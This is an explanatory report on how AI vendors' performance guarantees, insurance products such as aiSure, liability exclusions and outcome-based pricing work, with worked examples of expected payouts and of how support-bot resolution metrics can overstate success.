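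The outcomes in Hangzhou and British Columbia can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a customer about the airline's own rules, which the airline knew and could have checked, whereas the developer of a general assistant can't check every answer about every university. A company that puts a chatbot on its website to explain its refund policy is in Air Canada's position, whichever model it uses. If the chatbot promises 500 customers a refund that the policy excludes, the company may have to pay all of them, and it can recover the money from its vendor only as far as their contract allows.

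## Putting money behind a promised level

Insurance can cover refunds that a company owes because of its chatbot's mistakes. Armilla, an agency that sells AI insurance backed by Lloyd's of London, gives such an example in *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. Its policy would pay the settlement and agreed legal costs, minus a deductible that the company pays itself. This is liability insurance, so it pays only after someone makes a claim against the company. Under a performance guarantee, by contrast, the vendor owes money as soon as its tool misses the promised level. The vendor can carry that risk itself or pay an insurer to take it. A vendor can also charge only for work that succeeds, so that its income falls when its tool does badly.

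### How an insured guarantee works

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, launched a product called aiSure at the end of 2018 to back AI vendors' guarantees. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that it found few takers at first. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling a version with up to €15 million of cover, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, describes the arrangement in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. It works roughly as follows:

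1. The vendor and its customer agree on a metric, a threshold, and what the vendor will pay if the tool misses it.
2. The insurer compares the tool's past predictions with what actually happened, to judge whether the threshold is realistic.
3. The insurer sets a price and writes the threshold into the policy.
4. While the guarantee runs, the parties go on comparing predictions with outcomes, using data they already collect.
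5. If the result falls below the threshold, the vendor owes the customer the agreed payment, and the insurer covers it up to the policy's limit.

The insurer can settle claims quickly because nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless or find out why the tool failed. The customer also benefits before anything goes wrong, because the insurer is an outsider with its own money at stake and has examined the vendor's data. But the insurer only needs to know that the tool will probably reach the threshold, so it has no particular reason to check that the threshold is high enough to be useful.

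Bertram gives three examples of promises that Mosaic might cover: a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, and a tool that identifies 98% of fraudulent transactions. In all three, someone can usually learn the right answer later, when the house sells, the part breaks or a cardholder disputes a payment. The detection rates are harder to measure, because frauds that go unnoticed aren't counted. Suppose a tool catches 950 of 1,000 frauds and the victims report only 19 of the other 50. The tool caught 95% of the frauds, but its measured rate is 950 out of 969, or 98%.

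### What insurers cover for generative AI

Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists hallucinations among the risks the company covers, but none of its case studies involves a system that writes text. The systems they describe include tools that assess borrowers, detect fraud, value luxury goods and give early warning of earthquakes. Barker makes one of the clearest promises. It pays the difference if its valuation of a luxury asset is wrong, and Munich Re covers what Barker owes.

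Armilla offers warranties for systems closer to what most people now mean by AI. *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes one for a tool that reviews contracts and another for a chatbot that serves law firms and financial institutions. The chatbot's warranty promised accurate outputs and "minimal hallucinations". Armilla names neither client and publishes no thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether "minimal" meant 1% or 10%, or who decided what counted as a hallucination. A third warranty, for a bank's AI assistant, supported data security and resistance to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), but not the quality of its financial advice.

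The details Armilla does give suggest a focus on tasks with fairly definite answers. One named client, Private AI, has a warranty on software that removes personal details from data, and people can label those details in advance. Armilla's example for its liability policy is a hypothetical purchasing agent that falls below an agreed target for order accuracy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers. The policy also covers other people's financial losses from hallucinations, up to $5 million per model and $25 million per company. This coverage doesn't need a hallucination threshold, because the injured party's claim states the amount of the loss.

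An insurer could probably cover the 80% promise for research memos too, since the panel's grades would serve as outcomes. But the insurer would want a few hundred graded memos before setting a price, and the vendor would have to pay for the grading before selling anything.

### What a 97% promise costs

Suppose the ticket vendor promises that 97% of its summaries will contain no factual errors. At the end of the year, reviewers will grade 1,000 random summaries, and the vendor will pay the customer $100,000 if more than 30 are faulty. This test is more lenient than the one that allowed only 20 failures. In an earlier test, 20 of the tool's 1,000 summaries were faulty, so its tested accuracy is 98%.

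If the insurer knew that the true accuracy was exactly 98%, it would expect more than 30 errors only 1.3% of the time. The expected payout would be 1.3% of $100,000, or $1,300. But the earlier test may have been lucky. If the true accuracy is 97.5%, the chance of paying is 13%, and if it is 97%, the chance is 45%. The insurer therefore has to average over all the possibilities:

expected payout = payment × Σ P(true accuracy) × P(shortfall | true accuracy).

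If the insurer has no other information about such tools, the average chance of paying is about 8% and the expected payout is about $8,000. Most of that payout comes from uncertainty about the tool's true accuracy. With 10,000 graded summaries and the same 98% accuracy, the expected payout would be about $1,800, so a vendor with a long record should get a lower price.

The table shows how the cost depends on the promised level, again with 20 errors in the earlier 1,000 summaries.

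| Promised accuracy | Chance that the vendor has to pay | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.4% | $400 |
| 96.5% | 2% | $2,000 |
| 97% | 8% | $8,000 |
| 97.5% | 23% | $23,000 |
| 98% | 50% | $50,000 |

The premium rises steeply as the promise approaches the tested rate, because ordinary bad luck can then trigger a payment. The insurer must also charge for its costs and profit, and for the chance that the model or the tickets change during the year. A customer who insists on 98% would probably pay for most of its own compensation through a higher price. Promising 96% instead of 97% would cut the expected payout by 95%.

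Insurance creates another problem, which economists call moral hazard. A vendor that pays nothing when its tool gets worse has less reason to fix it. A deductible helps, because the vendor then bears part of every loss.

### Cover, silence and exclusions

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps what the insurance market was publicly offering in May 2026. It lists 55 kinds of AI threat, including hallucination and deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance products, endorsements (amendments to a policy) and exclusion regimes. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations, then discussed any they disagreed on. Language models helped find sources.

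| Public position | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The product explicitly covers the threat | 243 |
| It neither clearly covers nor excludes the threat | 127 |
| It excludes the threat | 91 |
| It doesn't apply, or there is too little public evidence | 969 |

Eight products appeared to cover hallucination. aiSure covered 12 of the 55 threats, while AIUC, a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, covered 44.

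These figures reflect what insurers advertise more than what their policies cover. The researchers usually could not see the policies, so if a product page mentioned hallucination, they counted it as covered. They call their count of covered threats an upper bound. The threats also overlap, so a finer or coarser list would change the totals. Some insurers back several of the products. None of the AI products had published claims data, which would show what they pay out in practice.

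A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 public reports of AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in performance when real inputs stop resembling the training data, but the reports included no cases of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Public reports can easily miss drift, because a tool whose failure rate slowly rises from 2% to 4% is unlikely to make the news.

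Many ordinary insurers are removing cover for AI, even as specialists add it. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover from a business's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the wording may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims over the use or development of any AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

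It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. But these records come from insurers' filings with state regulators, which allow an insurer to use an exclusion but do not show how many customers have it. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

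RAND, a research institute, studied insurers' filings and found that the largest group neither explicitly covers nor explicitly excludes AI losses, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Their customers may be covered, but may have to argue over policy wording that predates the technology.

Verisk's exclusions probably change little for the ticket vendor. A faulty summary usually costs somebody money without injuring anyone or damaging property, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid anyway. The exclusions matter much more to the maker of a health app that might give a patient the wrong dose.

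### When many products share one model

An insurer can afford to cover many guarantees because they don't usually all fail together. Suppose it covers 100 vendors, each with an 8% chance per year of owing $100,000. It should expect to pay about $800,000 a year. If the vendors' failures are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than 20 claims, or $2 million, in a year.

Now suppose all 100 vendors use the same language model and will miss their promised levels only if the developer releases a bad update. Each vendor's chance of missing is still 8% and the insurer's average cost is still $800,000, but the insurer now pays nothing in most years and $10 million in a year with a bad update. Real vendors fall between these extremes because their prompts and tickets differ, but a server fault like those Anthropic had in 2025 could affect many of them in the same week.

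Leung and colleagues consider losses that hit many insured companies at once the one truly new problem in insuring AI, and they found no public product that covers them. Hurricanes also cause many claims together, but insurers can define a hurricane by its wind speed and buy protection against it. A bad model update has no agreed measure of severity. The researchers consider several solutions, including shared insurance pools and government support. They expect the simplest to come first, such as contracts with suppliers and the use of more than one model.

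A vendor could keep a second developer's model as a backup, though this helps only if the vendor has tested that model on its customers' work. The insurer can also limit its payment on each guarantee, as Munich Re does, and limit how many vendors with the same supplier it covers. These limits protect the insurer but leave some customers with less cover than they need.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also warns about reliance on a few developers. It argues that explicit AI insurance with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

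### Paying for results

A vendor can also take on some of the risk without a guarantee by charging only when its tool succeeds. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "outcome" that its customer-support agent, Fin, delivers. In a customer story published by Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, an Intercom executive says the whole company now concentrates on raising resolution rates because it can succeed only if its users do.

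This is true only if the conversations billed as resolved actually solved the customer's problem. According to *Fin pricing*, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It assumes success after 24 hours of silence. A conversation that a customer abandons in frustration therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to an employee. Intercom does cancel the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question.

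Suppose 300 people in 1,000 conversations confirm that Fin solved their problem and 400 leave silently, 100 of them because they have given up. The reported resolution rate is 70%, but Fin solved only 60% of the problems. The company pays $693, which is about $1.16 for each problem solved. Intercom also charges for conversations handed to an employee if the company set up the handoff as part of a procedure, but these do not count towards the resolution rate.

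Zendesk, a competitor, has a stricter billing rule. After 72 hours without a reply, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges only for these "verified" resolutions and labels conversations that fail the check "contained". But the model evaluates the text of the conversation, so a confident answer about a refund policy that doesn't exist could easily pass.

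In May 2026 Zendesk began counting contained resolutions in the success rate it shows customers, as *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains. If 500 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, the rate rises from 50% to 70% with no change in the service. Zendesk told customers they might notice an increase, and it still does not charge for contained resolutions. But if a contract had promised a 60% "automated resolution rate" without defining it, the same service would have missed that level under the old formula and met it under the new one.

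### Should guarantees be normal?

Some commentators want promises about results to become standard. Strauss (2026), in *Enterprise AI has a trust problem*, argues that businesses need "contractual output guarantees, not best effort". Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, proposes that buyers pay vendors enough to cover their costs and tie part of the payment to agreed results. The two sides would record how well the work was going before the tool arrived, to measure any improvement. Their case is strong because vendors know more about their tools than buyers do, and such a promise would be expensive for a vendor with a poor tool.

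Intercom's guarantee for Fin is worth something to customers because Intercom does not seem sure to meet it for all of them. Intercom reports in *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* that Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average, yet it guarantees only 65%. The gap allows for customers whose questions are harder than average. Chance explains little of it, since it would move a customer's rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point with at least 250,000 conversations a month. Some customers do seem to have harder questions, because Lightspeed, which Intercom features in its advertising, reports that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of its conversations. The $1 million payment is also substantial, at about six months of fees for the smallest eligible customer at list prices.

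Intercom says its studies found that people also resolve 65% of conversations. A buyer should check this against its own staff, since a tool that meets the guarantee would do worse than employees who resolve 80%. The buyer also needs the promise in its own contract, because Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) sets out terms only for a separate offer, which refunds up to $1 million in Fin fees to new customers who are dissatisfied within 90 days. Intercom can withdraw that offer at any time.

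Vendors can also choose easy customers or easy work. Fini (2025), which sells a similar support agent, promises to resolve 90% of "eligible" queries during a customer's first 90 days. It excludes fraud reviews, legal escalations and some regulatory disputes, and accepts only businesses with at least a million tickets a year. If the exclusions covered 30% of a company's tickets, Fini could keep its promise by resolving 63% of all tickets. Such limits are reasonable if they reflect what the tool can do, but they make it impossible to compare one vendor's 90% promise with another's 65% promise. If Fini misses its target, it refunds only its fees for the 90 days, however much its mistakes cost the customer.

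Many of the people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Sweeney advises companies on how to adopt new technology. Armilla earns more if buyers demand insured warranties. Testudo sells cover for the risks that Verisk's exclusions remove from other policies, and its co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would use those exclusions immediately, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The Business Software Alliance, which told the US government that guarantees of factual accuracy are impossible, represents companies that would have to pay for failing to meet such guarantees.

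Despite these objections, a guarantee can be worth paying for, especially when both sides can easily check the outcome and a shortfall would hurt the buyer badly. A large company that could absorb the loss may do better to negotiate a lower price instead. A buyer who wants a guarantee can ask how many the vendor has sold and how often it has paid out. A vendor that has never paid out may have an excellent tool or may have promised very little, and its average result for similar customers would help the buyer tell which.
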